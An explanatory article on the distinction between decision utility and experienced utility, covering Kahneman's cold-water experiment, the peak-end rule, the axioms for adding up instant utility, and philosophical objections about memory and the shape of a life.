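# Decision utility and experienced utility: judging choices by how they turn out to feel

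## Two meanings of utility

Economists and psychologists use the word "utility" for whatever makes one outcome better for a person than another, but they use it in two senses. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which observers infer from what people choose. Experienced utility is the pleasure or displeasure a person feels during the outcome. Economists have worked mostly with decision utility since the early twentieth century. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two decision theorists, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, argued for bringing experienced utility back, so that researchers could check whether people choose what they will enjoy. People still disagree about whether a choice is a mistake when the two utilities differ.

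Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, illustrate the gap between decision utility and experienced utility with an example they credit to the economist Paul Romer. A patient with profound amnesia has two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and snatches back his hand in pain. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. An observer who saw only which toaster he used over a hundred breakfasts would find a roughly even split and conclude that the two were worth the same to him, while an observer who also recorded his gasps would see that using the left one was worse for him.

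The example shows that the two quantities can differ, but not which of them should determine what is good for the patient. He does not know about the wiring. If he did, he would presumably use the right-hand toaster, so a theorist who respects only informed choices would reject the left-hand one just as firmly as a theorist who counts pain. The hard cases involve people who know roughly how an outcome will feel and choose it anyway, or who think they know and are wrong. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that such people are common, and that the patient differs less from the rest of us than economists tend to assume.

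### The terms

In a hypothetical example, Ana spends each free Sunday afternoon either walking up a hill or reading a novel at home. Every half hour, her phone prompts her to rate how she feels at that moment from −10 to +10, with zero meaning "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". Each answer measures instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, as reported or recorded at that moment. Kahneman and colleagues also allow physiological signs, such as small changes in facial expression, to replace or supplement a report. The record of the whole afternoon is a utility profile.

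| | Hill walk | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted utility (Sunday morning) | about +5 throughout | about +2 throughout |
| Instant utility (during the afternoon) | −2 for two hours of climbing in drizzle, +8 for an hour at the top, +2 for two hours coming down | +3 for five hours |
| Total utility (hours × level, added up) | −4 + 8 + 4 = 8 | 15 |
| Remembered utility (Monday) | 5 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
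| Decision utility (the following Sunday) | she chooses it, and would pay up to $20 for the train | she passes it over, and would pay up to $8 for the book |

Predicted utility is a person's forecast of how an outcome will feel. Ana's forecast for the walk left out the drizzle. Remembered utility is her later overall rating of the episode, in which the hour at the top seems to have counted much more than the two hours getting there. An economist can infer decision utility from what she does next, either from a choice between the two afternoons or, less directly, from what she would pay for each.

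Total utility is the value of a whole episode, computed from its instant utilities by stated rules. The table uses the simplest rule, temporal integration, which adds up instant utility over time (Kahneman and colleagues derive it from a short set of axioms). Nobody ever feels total utility. Ana had many moments at +3 with her novel, but none at +15. An analyst builds the total from the profile, so Kahneman and colleagues call it a normative concept, meaning that it concerns how people should evaluate an episode, not how they do. The claim that Ana would have had the better Sunday at home therefore depends on both her reports and the rule for adding them. Adding them also requires that a point be worth the same everywhere on her scale, so that an hour at +8 outweighs two hours at +3.

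Much also depends on where the episode ends. *Back to Bentham?*, for example, treats a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it as a single outcome. Suppose Ana spends an hour and a half of an otherwise neutral Monday telling colleagues about the view, at +6. That adds 9 points and raises the walk's total to 17, above the novel's, even though her Sunday was the same.

Kahneman and colleagues count both instant utility and remembered utility as kinds of experienced utility. This grouping can be confusing, because a rating Ana gives on Monday is a judgment about Sunday and can conflict with everything she reported that day. It is clearer to use "experienced utility" only for what she feels at the time.

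### From pleasure to choice

The title *Back to Bentham?* refers to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher whose account of utility shaped nineteenth-century economics. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which both point out what we ought to do and determine what we shall do. Strictly, he used "utility" to mean an object's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain, not the pleasure itself. Ana's novel therefore has utility, and her enjoyment is the result. Pleasure was still the measure, however, and if pain and pleasure both drive conduct and set the standard for it, a lasting gap between what people choose and what pleases them most is hard to explain. Bentham also proposed money as a gauge. If a person would as soon have one pleasure as another that money buys, the two count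 as equal.

The economists who took up his idea in the 1870s wanted a science as rigorous as physics, but they almost immediately had trouble with measurement. Muramatsu's *The death and resurrection of 'economics with psychology'* describes how William Stanley Jevons, in a book of 1871, made pleasure and pain the ultimate objects of economics but denied that anyone could measure utility. Jevons and his contemporaries relied instead on the money a buyer gives up for a good. *Retrospectives* (Colander, 2007) recounts that Francis Edgeworth thought utility was directly measurable and looked to new work in "physio-psychology" for a way to measure it. In an 1881 passage that Kahneman and colleagues quote, he imagined a perfect instrument "continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual" and tracing it as a curve on a moving surface. The quantity of happiness between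 two times is then the area between the curve and the zero line, which is the same sum that Ana's table does with cruder measurements.

Nobody built Edgeworth's machine, and around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto decided that economics could do without it. "Who can say what pleasure is double another pleasure?" he wrote to the philosopher Benedetto Croce. He proposed finding combinations of goods between which a person is indifferent, such as some bread and wine or a little less bread and a little more wine, and joining them up in curves. Any set of numbers that ranks higher curves above lower ones can serve as an index of utility. Only the order of these numbers has meaning, so the theory no longer uses the idea of "twice as much" pleasure. Pareto remarked that the equations are the same whether the economist starts from pleasure as a quantity or merely from the fact of choice.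 His approach broke with earlier neoclassical economics, which, as Bruni and Sugden (2007) point out in *The road not taken*, had rested on theoretical and experimental psychology, much as behavioural economics does now.

In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen replaced marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more of a good, with the rate at which a person would trade one good for another. Four years later Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference by choice itself, an approach known as revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely declined to adopt this definition, and Samuelson may have changed his own mind. Economists kept the more modest practice of inferring utility from choices and then using it to explain those choices.

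Kahneman and colleagues describe two standard arguments for leaving experienced utility out. One is that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling. The other is that nobody needs to, because rational agents who want to make the most of their experience will do so, and their choices then contain all the information there is. But if feelings can't be measured, no one can check whether choosers maximize them, and the claim that they do becomes an assumption that shapes how economists interpret other facts but is never tested itself. That is the main complaint in *Back to Bentham?*, which treats measuring experience as difficult but possible.

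Muramatsu's history describes a further motive for basing utility on choices alone. Psychologists of the time, including William James, found no evidence that people act only to gain pleasure and avoid pain, and some ridiculed the doctrine, which embarrassed the economists who relied on it. In 1892 Irving Fisher avoided the problem by postulating only that each individual acts as he desires, whatever the desire is. His reason for ignoring pleasure was nearly the opposite of the one Kahneman and colleagues report, which is that people's choices already maximize it. Fisher could ignore it because people want all sorts of things. The difference matters mainly when someone chooses the less pleasant of two options. An economist who assumes that people maximize pleasure would have to call the choice an error, while Fisher would conclude that the person desired something else.

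### Consistency and outcomes

Once utility means whatever choices reveal, the natural test of rationality is whether a person's choices are consistent. In Samuelson's version of the test, if Ana takes the walk when she could have had the novel, she must never take the novel when she could have had the walk. When a person's choices fit a single ranking, an economist can assign numbers to the options so that the person always chooses the available option with the highest number, and can describe the person as maximizing utility.

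The conditions are stronger for risky choices, and in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais showed how easily people break them. In the example Muramatsu sets out, many people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Many of the same people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second pair of options differs from the first only in that an 89 per cent chance of nothing has become an 89 per cent chance of $1 million in both options. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a change common to both options should not affect which one a person prefers. An analyst can detect this violation without knowing how it feels to win. But the standard of consistency needs a defence, as any other standard does. When the psychologists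 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky told people that their choices had this pattern and let them revise, most kept their original choices.

Kahneman and colleagues add a test of whether choices lead to the experiences the chooser would enjoy most. Ana passes the consistency test every week because she always picks the walk, but if the episode ends on Sunday evening, she fails the outcome test every week by 7 points. The amnesic patient also fails the outcome test but passes the consistency test, because indifference between two toasters is coherent. Reversing any consistent ranking of options produces an equally consistent one, so someone who reliably chose the most miserable option would never violate Samuelson's rule. Conversely, a diner who takes soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Tuesday breaks the rule but loses nothing if the two are equally pleasant.

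So the statement "people maximize utility" is close to true by construction if it refers to decision utility and people's choices are consistent. If it refers to experienced utility, it is an empirical claim that could be false. Kahneman and colleagues describe experiments in which people with ordinary memories chose to repeat the longer of two unpleasant episodes, though the shorter would have spared them some pain. Kahneman and colleagues do not offer the outcome test as a general theory of rationality, because they say it applies only where a separate value judgment has already made experience a relevant criterion. If Ana walks to keep her heart healthy, she may simply be accepting the loss of 7 points for that benefit.

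Anyone who builds a preference learner, an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, faces the same question. Suppose such a system plans Ana's Sundays from a year of her choices. It will rank the walk first. Whether it should keep booking walks depends on whether those fifty-two choices were good decisions or mistakes. The choices alone don't show which, because Ana would make the same ones whether she values what the walk gives her or misremembers the drizzle. The designer therefore has to get a standard for what counts as a mistake from somewhere else. Treating every choice as correct is also a standard, and a system built on it would send the amnesic patient to the left-hand toaster about half the time.

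## The case for judging choices by later experience

In *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption*, Kahneman (1994) argued that choices should be judged by their outcomes because consistent preferences are not enough to make a person rational. This is close to ordinary speech. People usually call a decision irrational when it harms the interests of the person who makes it, while theorists, as Kahneman points out, use the word for a breach of formal rules. Using formal rules alone, an analyst can fault only combinations of preferences, like the pair in Allais's lotteries. With an independent way to evaluate outcomes, an analyst can also judge a single choice to be wrong, and Kahneman proposed experienced utility as one such way.

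Judging choices by their outcomes can also vindicate people who fail a test of consistency, like the diner who switched between soup and salad. Many people choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words, and theorists usually consider this irrational. Keys and Schwartz (2007) reply that the psychological processes behind such choices often continue while the person lives with the result. For instance, a shopper who sees a price as a discount may go on enjoying the bargain at home, and would have enjoyed it less if the same price had been described as the normal one. Her choice breaks a formal rule but doesn't leave her worse off. Keys and Schwartz conclude that formal principles are not a good enough standard for decisions, and that a better one would take subjective experience seriously.

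### The procedure

To run the test, an analyst would:

1. let a person live through each option and record instant utility as it happens;
2. compute each option's total utility from its profile, using a rule that the analyst has stated and defended;
3. offer the person a repeat of one option and note which one she takes;
4. compare the choice with the totals.

If people systematically take the option with the lower total, and nothing else about it makes up for the difference, the pattern counts as a choice error under this test. Steps 1 and 2 don't use anyone's choices, so the comparison in step 4 could come out either way. Offering a repeat also removes the most obvious excuse for a bad choice, since the person has already tried both options. Step 2 is the contentious one, because people can reasonably disagree about how to add up moments.

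### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, designed an experiment in which the second step needs almost no theory. They paid 32 male students at the University of California, aged 19 to 39, $10 each for a one-hour session. Each man expected to put a hand in painfully cold water three times, and had tried the water with both hands for five seconds before agreeing to take part. The experimenter told him the study was about differences between the two hands, and gave no hint that the trials would differ in any other way.

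In the short trial, he kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and then left it there for 30 seconds more, while hidden pumps gradually warmed the water to about 15°C, which is still painful. Half the men did the short trial first. Throughout each trial, the man adjusted a control that lit between 0 and 14 red lights to show how much discomfort he felt, and a computer recorded the level every second. After each trial he spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. The experimenter then asked which of the two trials he wanted to repeat as his third. (There was no third trial.)

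At the 60-second mark, average discomfort was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the first minute felt much the same in both. Discomfort fell by an average of 2.65 points over the last half-minute of the long trial, though not for everyone.

| Group | Number who chose to repeat the long trial |
|---|---|
| Men whose discomfort fell by two points or more | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Men whose discomfort fell by one point or less, or rose | 5 of 11 (45%) |
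| All men in the main experiment | 22 of 32 (69%) |
| Replication without the discomfort meter | 24 of 37 (65%) |

If the men had been trying to minimize their pain, none of them would have chosen the long trial. For the 21 in the first row, average discomfort fell from 8.5 to 4.4, so the long trial ended much less badly than the short one, but it still hurt. The 11 in the second row got an extra half-minute of pain without a noticeably better ending, and nearly half of them chose to go through it again. Under the peak-end rule, memory follows the average of the worst and final moments. That average was about the same in both trials for these men, so the rule predicts a near-even split.

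The preference persisted in the replication even without continuous pain ratings, which might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments. Both samples are small, but together two-thirds of people (46 of 69) chose more pain over less.

After choosing, the men in the main experiment rated the long trial, on average, as less uncomfortable overall and easier to cope with than the short one. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues call these judgments "simply wrong", because the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. The men were better at judging time. Seventeen correctly said the long trial had lasted longer, nine saw no difference and six thought it had been shorter. After comparing the durations, one man muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The men made little use of what they knew about duration. Their choices correlated strongly with which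 trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80) and hardly at all with which they thought had lasted longer (0.16).

### Why they call it a mistake

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin consider several reasons the men might have had for wanting the extra half-minute. Interviews after the experiment gave no sign that anyone wanted to test his endurance, and all of the men pulled their hands out quickly once they could. Nobody described the final stretch of the long trial as pleasant. The warm towel brought pleasurable relief, but the relief was greater after the short trial, which is a reason to choose the short one.

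A man might also have knowingly accepted the extra pain in exchange for a better memory, but Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues found nothing in the men's remarks to suggest this. They think the men relied on memory and chose the trial they remembered with less dislike, just as people return to a restaurant they remember fondly. They also imagine interrupting the long trial after 60 seconds to offer a choice between a dry towel and another half-minute in slowly warming water. They do not believe that the men who picked the long trial would have kept their hands in. They didn't test this, but it seems unlikely that many would have.

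Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin mention some unpublished experiments that come closer to testing the point. When people saw descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always chose the one with less pain. When they judged the descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule instead, and so implicitly favoured the longer trial. These choices were hypothetical, and the people making them had not been through the cold-water trials. Still, the results suggest that the men would accept the standard by which their choice was a mistake if they saw the two trials laid out together. This makes the charge of error much stronger than if an outsider had decided for the men that only pain matters.

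Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin compare judging past episodes to speaking grammatically or making deductions. People do all of these routinely and can break the rules without noticing. Some economists accept standards for decisions but not for judgments about the past. Kahneman and his coauthors offer them another interpretation, in which total utility is what a benevolent planner would try to maximize.

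People can agree that the choice is a mistake and still disagree about how others should respond to it. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues imagine a doctor who adds a period of diminishing pain to the end of a painful procedure, only to leave the patient with a better memory of it. Few patients would agree to this if the doctor explained it beforehand. But patients who had been through both versions would generally ask for the longer one again, and doctors usually consider first-hand experience better information than a description. The paper leaves open which preference should count.

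Philosophers have disagreed about the case. John Broome thinks it would be wrong to add the pain, because pain is intrinsically bad. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects this explanation and proposes other interpretations of the cold-water data, on which preferring the long trial need not be irrational. Gustafson (2000), in *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences*, agrees with her and adds support from the science of pain. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, denies that the findings create a serious ethical dilemma. Beardman and Gustafson dispute the inference that the men made a mistake by choosing more pain, but not the finding that they chose it.

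### Four axioms

The verdict on the cold-water experiment relies on temporal monotonicity, the rule that adding painful moments cannot make an episode better. That rule does not apply when one episode is longer and the other more intense. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin therefore worked out what someone would have to accept to rank any two episodes by how their moments feel.

In their axioms, a utility profile f gives the instant utility f(t) at each time t. The profile f & g is f followed immediately by g. The notation f ≽ g means that f has at least as much total utility as g, and f ~ g means that they have the same total utility.

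- Axiom 1: adding a neutral stretch changes nothing. If n is zero throughout, then f & n ~ f and n & f ~ f.
- Axiom 2: raising instant utility never makes an episode worse. If f and g last equally long and f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g.
- Axiom 3: replacing part of an episode with something better improves the whole. If f ≽ g, then f & h ≽ g & h and h & f ≽ h & g, and if f is strictly better than g, the combinations that contain f are strictly better too.
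- Axiom 4: adding the same amount to two profiles, for the same length of time, does not change their order. Let f⁺ be f raised by a constant c over some stretch of time, and g⁺ be g raised by c over an equally long stretch. Then f ≽ g if and only if f⁺ ≽ g⁺.

Axiom 1 lets an analyst compare episodes of different lengths by padding the shorter one with neutral time. This requires people to recognize a neutral state reliably. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend this requirement with a demonstration in which someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in slightly warmer water. After a while both hands feel the same, neither hot nor cold. They argue that different conditions can produce the neutral feeling, but that the feeling itself is constant. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) likewise gives the scale from bad to good a natural zero.

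### Two theorems

Theorem 1 states that Axioms 1 to 3 hold if and only if there is a function v, which never decreases and has v(0) = 0, such that

f ≽ g exactly when ∫ v(f(t)) dt ≥ ∫ v(g(t)) dt.

(The theorem also assumes that total utility ranks all profiles and that tiny changes in a profile never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.) The function v converts a reported level of feeling into the value of a minute at that level. It need not be a straight line, so it can give intense pain extra weight if the reported number understates how bad the pain is.

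The proof divides time into equal slots. Axioms 1 and 3 together imply that what happens in one slot does not affect the value of what happens in another. A 1968 result by W. M. Gorman then shows that the total must be a sum with one term for each slot. By Axiom 1, an hour at +5 surrounded by neutral hours is worth the same wherever it falls, so the same function v applies to every slot. Making the slots ever smaller turns the sum into an integral.

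Theorem 2 states that Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if

f ≽ g exactly when ∫ f(t) dt ≥ ∫ g(t) dt.

The function v has dropped out, leaving the sum of instant utility over time. To see why, suppose two identical episodes are each at level x for the first half and neutral for the second. If we add a small amount e to the second half of one and to the first half of the other, they are still equally good by Axiom 4. So "x, then e" is worth the same as "x + e, then neutral", which means v(x) + v(e) = v(x + e). A function that never decreases and satisfies this everywhere must be a straight line, so a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, as the table of Ana's two Sundays assumed.

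### How much the verdict needs

The case against the long trial requires very little of this. Let s be the profile of the short trial and p the profile of the extra half-minute, so that the long trial is s & p. Pad the short trial with a neutral half-minute, n. By Axiom 1, s & n ~ s. Utility is below zero throughout p, so the long trial is never above the padded short trial and sometimes below it. By Axiom 2, s & n ≽ s & p, and so s ≽ s & p. The argument assumes only that the first minute felt the same in both trials, as the averages suggest, and that the men could tell pain from no pain. It does not require adding up discomfort over time or assuming that a discomfort of 8 is twice as bad as a discomfort of 4.

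The two axioms imply only that the long trial is no better than the short one, so the two could be equally bad. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* uses a stronger version of temporal monotonicity, in which extra pain at the end always makes an episode worse. Few people would deny that this holds for an extra half-minute with a hand in cold water.

Varey and Kahneman found the same pattern in a 1992 study that Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues describe. Subjects read discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during something unpleasant, such as loud drilling, and then judged how bad the whole episode had been. They judged 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The peak and final ratings together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in people's judgments, and adding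 duration explained only another 3 per cent.

The table below gives these two series and two more for comparison. The squared column gives extra weight to strong discomfort, so that an 8 counts as four times as bad as a 4. Higher figures are worse in every column.

| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Sum of squares | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 93 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 109 | 6 |
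| 8-5-2 | 15 | 93 | 5 |
| 4-4-4-4 | 16 | 64 | 4 |

The plain sum and the sum of squares both make 2-5-8-4 worse than 2-5-8, as would any other v that counts a rating of 4 as bad at all. The peak-end average instead falls from 8 to 6, which matches what people said. But the plain sum makes 4-4-4-4 slightly worse than 2-5-8, while the sum of squares makes it clearly better. Temporal monotonicity can't rank these two series, because neither contains the other. An analyst has to know how bad an 8 is compared with a 4 before calling either choice a mistake.

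That knowledge has to come from further judgments about trade-offs. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev 2023) gives the example of a planner who judges one minute at −5 to be equivalent to two minutes at −3. This fixes v(−5) at twice v(−3), and with enough such judgments the planner could work out the rest of the function. But the planner has to get those judgments right, and they are harder to make than the judgment that extra pain is bad.

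The problem affects Ana's Sundays too. Her novel beat the walk by 15 points to 8 on the plain sum. If v squares each level and keeps its sign, the walk scores 64 (one hour at 64, two at 4 and two at −4) and the novel scores 45 (five hours at 9), so the walk becomes the better afternoon even though her reports haven't changed. A critic who says she chooses badly every week is therefore relying on Axiom 4 or some other argument for a particular v, which a critic of the cold-water choice doesn't need.

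Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin note a constraint that holds whatever v turns out to be. An episode with ten minutes of pleasure and fifty minutes of mild pain has a positive total only if the pleasure, after conversion by v, is on average more than five times as strong as the pain. Someone who neglects duration could easily remember the episode as good even if the pleasure was much weaker than that. They suspect that this helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction, but they offer no data to support it.

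### Time and order

Anyone who uses the theorems must also accept time neutrality, meaning that a moment counts the same whenever it occurs. In the formal model, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin use "stopwatch time instead of calendar time", so an hour at +3 adds the same amount whether it comes this week or in ten years, and the gap between two episodes doesn't affect their combined total.

Most economists accept that a rational person may discount the future. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think economists accept this because they look only at decisions. To a person deciding today, tomorrow's headache looks smaller than tonight's party. Total utility evaluates a complete profile, so the date of the evaluation is irrelevant. Suppose a habit brings 10 points of pleasure now and 12 points of pain next year. Someone who discounts next year by half counts the pain as 6 and thinks the habit is worth 4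 points, but its total utility is −2 points. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin recommend time neutrality for personal prudence as well as for planning, because discounting favours such self-destructive habits.

Mitrouchev connects their position with that of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he does not care about at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain. He allowed that a person could sensibly choose the worse pain for some other reason, such as penance or a wish to toughen himself. So time neutrality only rules out giving weight to a date for its own sake.

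Mitrouchev is not fully persuaded. He describes a man who rates his mornings −2 because he has to get up for work, and his evenings with his cat 7, and suggests that the man may reasonably give the evenings extra weight. But the example doesn't show that the time of day matters in itself. If the evenings matter more because he enjoys them more, the 7 already reflects that. If he values time with the cat for some other reason, then experience is not the only thing that matters to him.

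A more serious objection concerns order. Under the theorems, total utility depends only on how long a person spends at each level, so 8-5-2 must be as bad as 2-5-8. In everyday life, though, order seems to matter. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin agree that an activity can't be valued separately from what surrounds it, since a strenuous walk in the afternoon is worth less after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. But they reply that the axioms apply to instant utilities, not activities. If tennis has made Ana tired, her ratings on the hill will be lower, and so will the total.

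Mitrouchev objects that the order of experiences affects their total utility. In the example, John plays football and then drinks a beer, rating the football 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the football −3, for a total of 2. But changing the order changes how John feels during each activity, so under the theory the totals should differ. A counterexample would need the same feelings in a different order and a good reason to think one order better.

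Kahneman offered a thought experiment in 2000, which Mitrouchev discusses, about whether the order of pleasures matters. A man unexpectedly wins $500 and $10,000 and then dies. He would do better to win the smaller prize first, because he would hardly enjoy it after the larger one. But suppose we know only that he had two pleasures just before he died, one much greater than the other. Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. Some people will still feel that a story that ends well is better. The thought experiment does not refute them, but it separates their view from the observation that earlier events change how later ones feel.

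The joining of moments is disputed. Nebel, in *The Sum of Well-Being*, looks for a way to make sense of adding well-being and considers joining segments of lives end to end. He finds that this proposal, like the alternatives, carries highly controversial commitments about the good. Other theorists continue to use the integral. Fryxell (2019), in *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, derives it from people's preferences over experiences, replacing pleasure with the intensity of preference at each instant. Alexandrie (2025), in *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited*, calls the integral view of lifetime well-being compelling and commonly held. A critic of the cold-water choice doesn't need to settle this dispute, because temporal monotonicity follows from Axioms 1 and 2 without Axiom 3, which separates one period from another.

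### The separate value judgment

Even a perfect total would measure only how an episode felt. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say the set of cases where a "separate value judgment" makes experience relevant "is certainly not empty", but they do not explain how to recognize those cases.

In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) notes that experience is nearly always relevant to judging a choice in a weak sense, since how something feels is one thing worth considering. He looks for a stronger sense, in which total utility captures what is normatively important about an episode, so that choosing the lower total is a mistake. He proposes two conditions for this. The first, comprehensiveness, requires the measurement to capture everything a person feels at each moment. Rating only pain during a medical procedure may not meet this condition, because the patient may also feel fear, hope or curiosity. The second,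 personal independence, requires that the episode add the same amount of utility to any life and change nothing else in that life.

Read has not been able to think of an episode that meets the second condition. Recalling a painful colonoscopy he had as a doctoral student still makes him double up. Extending an episode to include its after-effects helps, but some always remain outside it until it covers a whole life. He tentatively concludes that there may be very few suitable cases, or even none.

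Kahneman (1997) anticipated part of this problem in a note to the later reprint of his article. He says that temporal monotonicity does not apply if the added pain or pleasure changes what the person feels afterwards, whether through relief, an after-glow or later recollection. This exception could in principle apply to the cold-water experiment, and a rough calculation shows how much recollection that would require. For the 21 men whose pain clearly fell, discomfort dropped from 8.5 to 4.4 over the extra half-minute. If it fell evenly, they endured about 190 point-seconds of additional pain. Suppose that recalling the short trial was half a point more unpleasant at each moment than recalling the long one. A man would then have to spend about six and a half minutes recalling it before the long trial caused less discomfort overall. Most people probably don't dwell on a minute of cold water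 for that long, but they may well spend that long recalling a frightening operation.

The cold-water verdict also holds under a weaker sense of relevance than the one Read looks for, in which pain counts for something and nothing else favours the long trial. The men received the same payment whichever trial they chose, and the extra half-minute did nothing for their health or for anyone else. Even a person who cares about many things besides comfort would have a reason to avoid the extra pain and no apparent reason to accept it. So the set of cases is probably not empty, provided that "relevant" has this weaker meaning.

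With that weaker meaning, however, the test can settle a choice only when no other consideration favors a different option. Read illustrates such a conflict with the life of Vincent van Gogh, or at least the van Gogh of legend, who struggled for years to master his craft and got no reward for it. An accurate record of his instant utility might well show a worse life than that of an unremarkable but contented man. Van Gogh might still have preferred his own life after seeing both records.

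## The case for judging choices by memory and life satisfaction

If van Gogh had seen both records and still preferred his own life, he would have been judging that life as a whole. Many people think such a judgment should count for more than a record of how each moment felt. The same disagreement arises over Ana's Sundays. She chooses badly every week if we go by her reports on the day, but well if we go by her Monday ratings.

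### The ruined symphony

In his TED talk *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, Kahneman (2010) described a man at one of his lectures who had listened to a recording of a symphony that was glorious until a dreadful screech at the very end. The man said, with some emotion, that the noise had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman disagreed, because the man had already had 20 minutes of glorious music. The noise had ruined only his memory of the music, but that memory was all he got to keep.

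Kahneman used the story to introduce two "selves", which are points of view within one person. The experiencing self lives through each moment, and the remembering self looks back and judges. Ana's experiencing self answers when her phone prompts her to report how she feels now, and her remembering self answers when a colleague asks on Monday how the walk was.

The man may have been using his memory to measure the past, and memory can be wrong. If he meant that he had not enjoyed the first 20 minutes, he was mistaken. But remembering is also an experience, and it may have upset him each time he thought about the recording. Suppose he felt +8 during the 20 minutes of music and −8 during 15 seconds of screeching. His total is then 158 point-minutes, and he would have to brood about the noise for 79 minutes at −2 to cancel it. Someone might brood that long over several years. Or he might come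 to enjoy telling the story, and the screech could then add to his total.

So lasting memories are a reason to record experience for longer while keeping it as the standard. How much they matter depends on how often people revisit them. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Kahneman called many people's holidays an investment in memories, and said that whether they invest too much probably depends on how much they revisit those memories later. He seldom revisited his own and almost never went back to old photographs on purpose.

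The man may also have meant that a performance with a spoiled ending wasn't worth much, however good the rest had been. That would be a judgment about the whole performance, and a minute-by-minute record of his pleasure couldn't disprove it.

### Could a better memory repay the cold water?

A better memory would make up for the extra half-minute of cold water only if the men spent several minutes recalling the trial, and their comparisons suggest that the improvement in memory was modest. On a scale from −5 to +5, where a negative number meant that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, their average answer was −0.91. This number doesn't measure how unpleasant either trial was to recall, but it gives little reason to think that remembering the short one would distress them much.

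The men also already had both memories when they chose, and would keep them whichever trial they repeated. A man who preferred his memory of the long trial had a reason to be glad he had been through it. But he had a reason to repeat it only if he wanted another memory like it, or thought he could judge from the memory which trial would hurt less.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues think the men relied on their memories to choose, and were not trying to end up with a better memory. They point out that remembered feelings are the only guide people have for many decisions, so it seems natural to repeat whatever they now remember most favourably. They did not report asking the men whether they would accept extra pain for a better memory, so a few may have chosen for that reason.

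A more pleasant memory of a treatment can also have practical benefits. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues note that such memories may affect patients' morale and willingness to follow medical advice. If a gentler ending brings a patient back for an examination that catches a disease early, the extra discomfort may be worth it even when judged by experience alone. The case is harder when only the memory improves, so that patients would refuse the extra pain in advance but ask for it again afterwards. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues concede that the question of which preference is authoritative "may not have a straightforward answer".

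A defender of memory can use this concession, because the patients who ask for the longer version have tried both. But the men who preferred the long trial falsely believed that it had caused less discomfort overall. If a man learned that this was false and still wanted the long trial, his preference would deserve more weight.

### The shape of a life

A stronger argument against adding up moments does not depend on memory. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then rises through setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through midlife disasters to a miserable old age. Suppose each moment in one life can be paired with an equally good moment in the other, so that the sums are equal. Velleman thinks most people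 would still consider the rising life better. Philosophers call this idea the shape-of-a-life hypothesis, and Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, considers it plausible and asks what best explains it.

Velleman expects people to explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse. He doubts the possible reply that they are not imagining equal sums because they assume that adults' joys and miseries are more intense than children's. He also points out that if the value of a life were a simple sum, a happy childhood would limit how badly the whole life could turn out. But nobody who has read the first few chapters of a biography thinks that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good".

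The preference for the rising life might instead come from the peak-end rule, the same habit of mind that led the men to choose more cold water. The two lives have the same best and worst moments and differ in how they end, so anyone who judged them by that rule would also prefer the rising one.

Velleman's other examples are harder to explain away. In one, borrowed from the philosopher Michael Slote, a politician spends years out of power and finally wins high office. Velleman imagines that the same man instead wins the lottery and retires young. Suppose he is equally well off at every moment in both versions. The peaks and endings then match, so the peak-end rule can't explain a preference for either. Velleman still thinks the election adds more to the man's life, because it makes his struggles worthwhile, while the lottery win makes them unnecessary.

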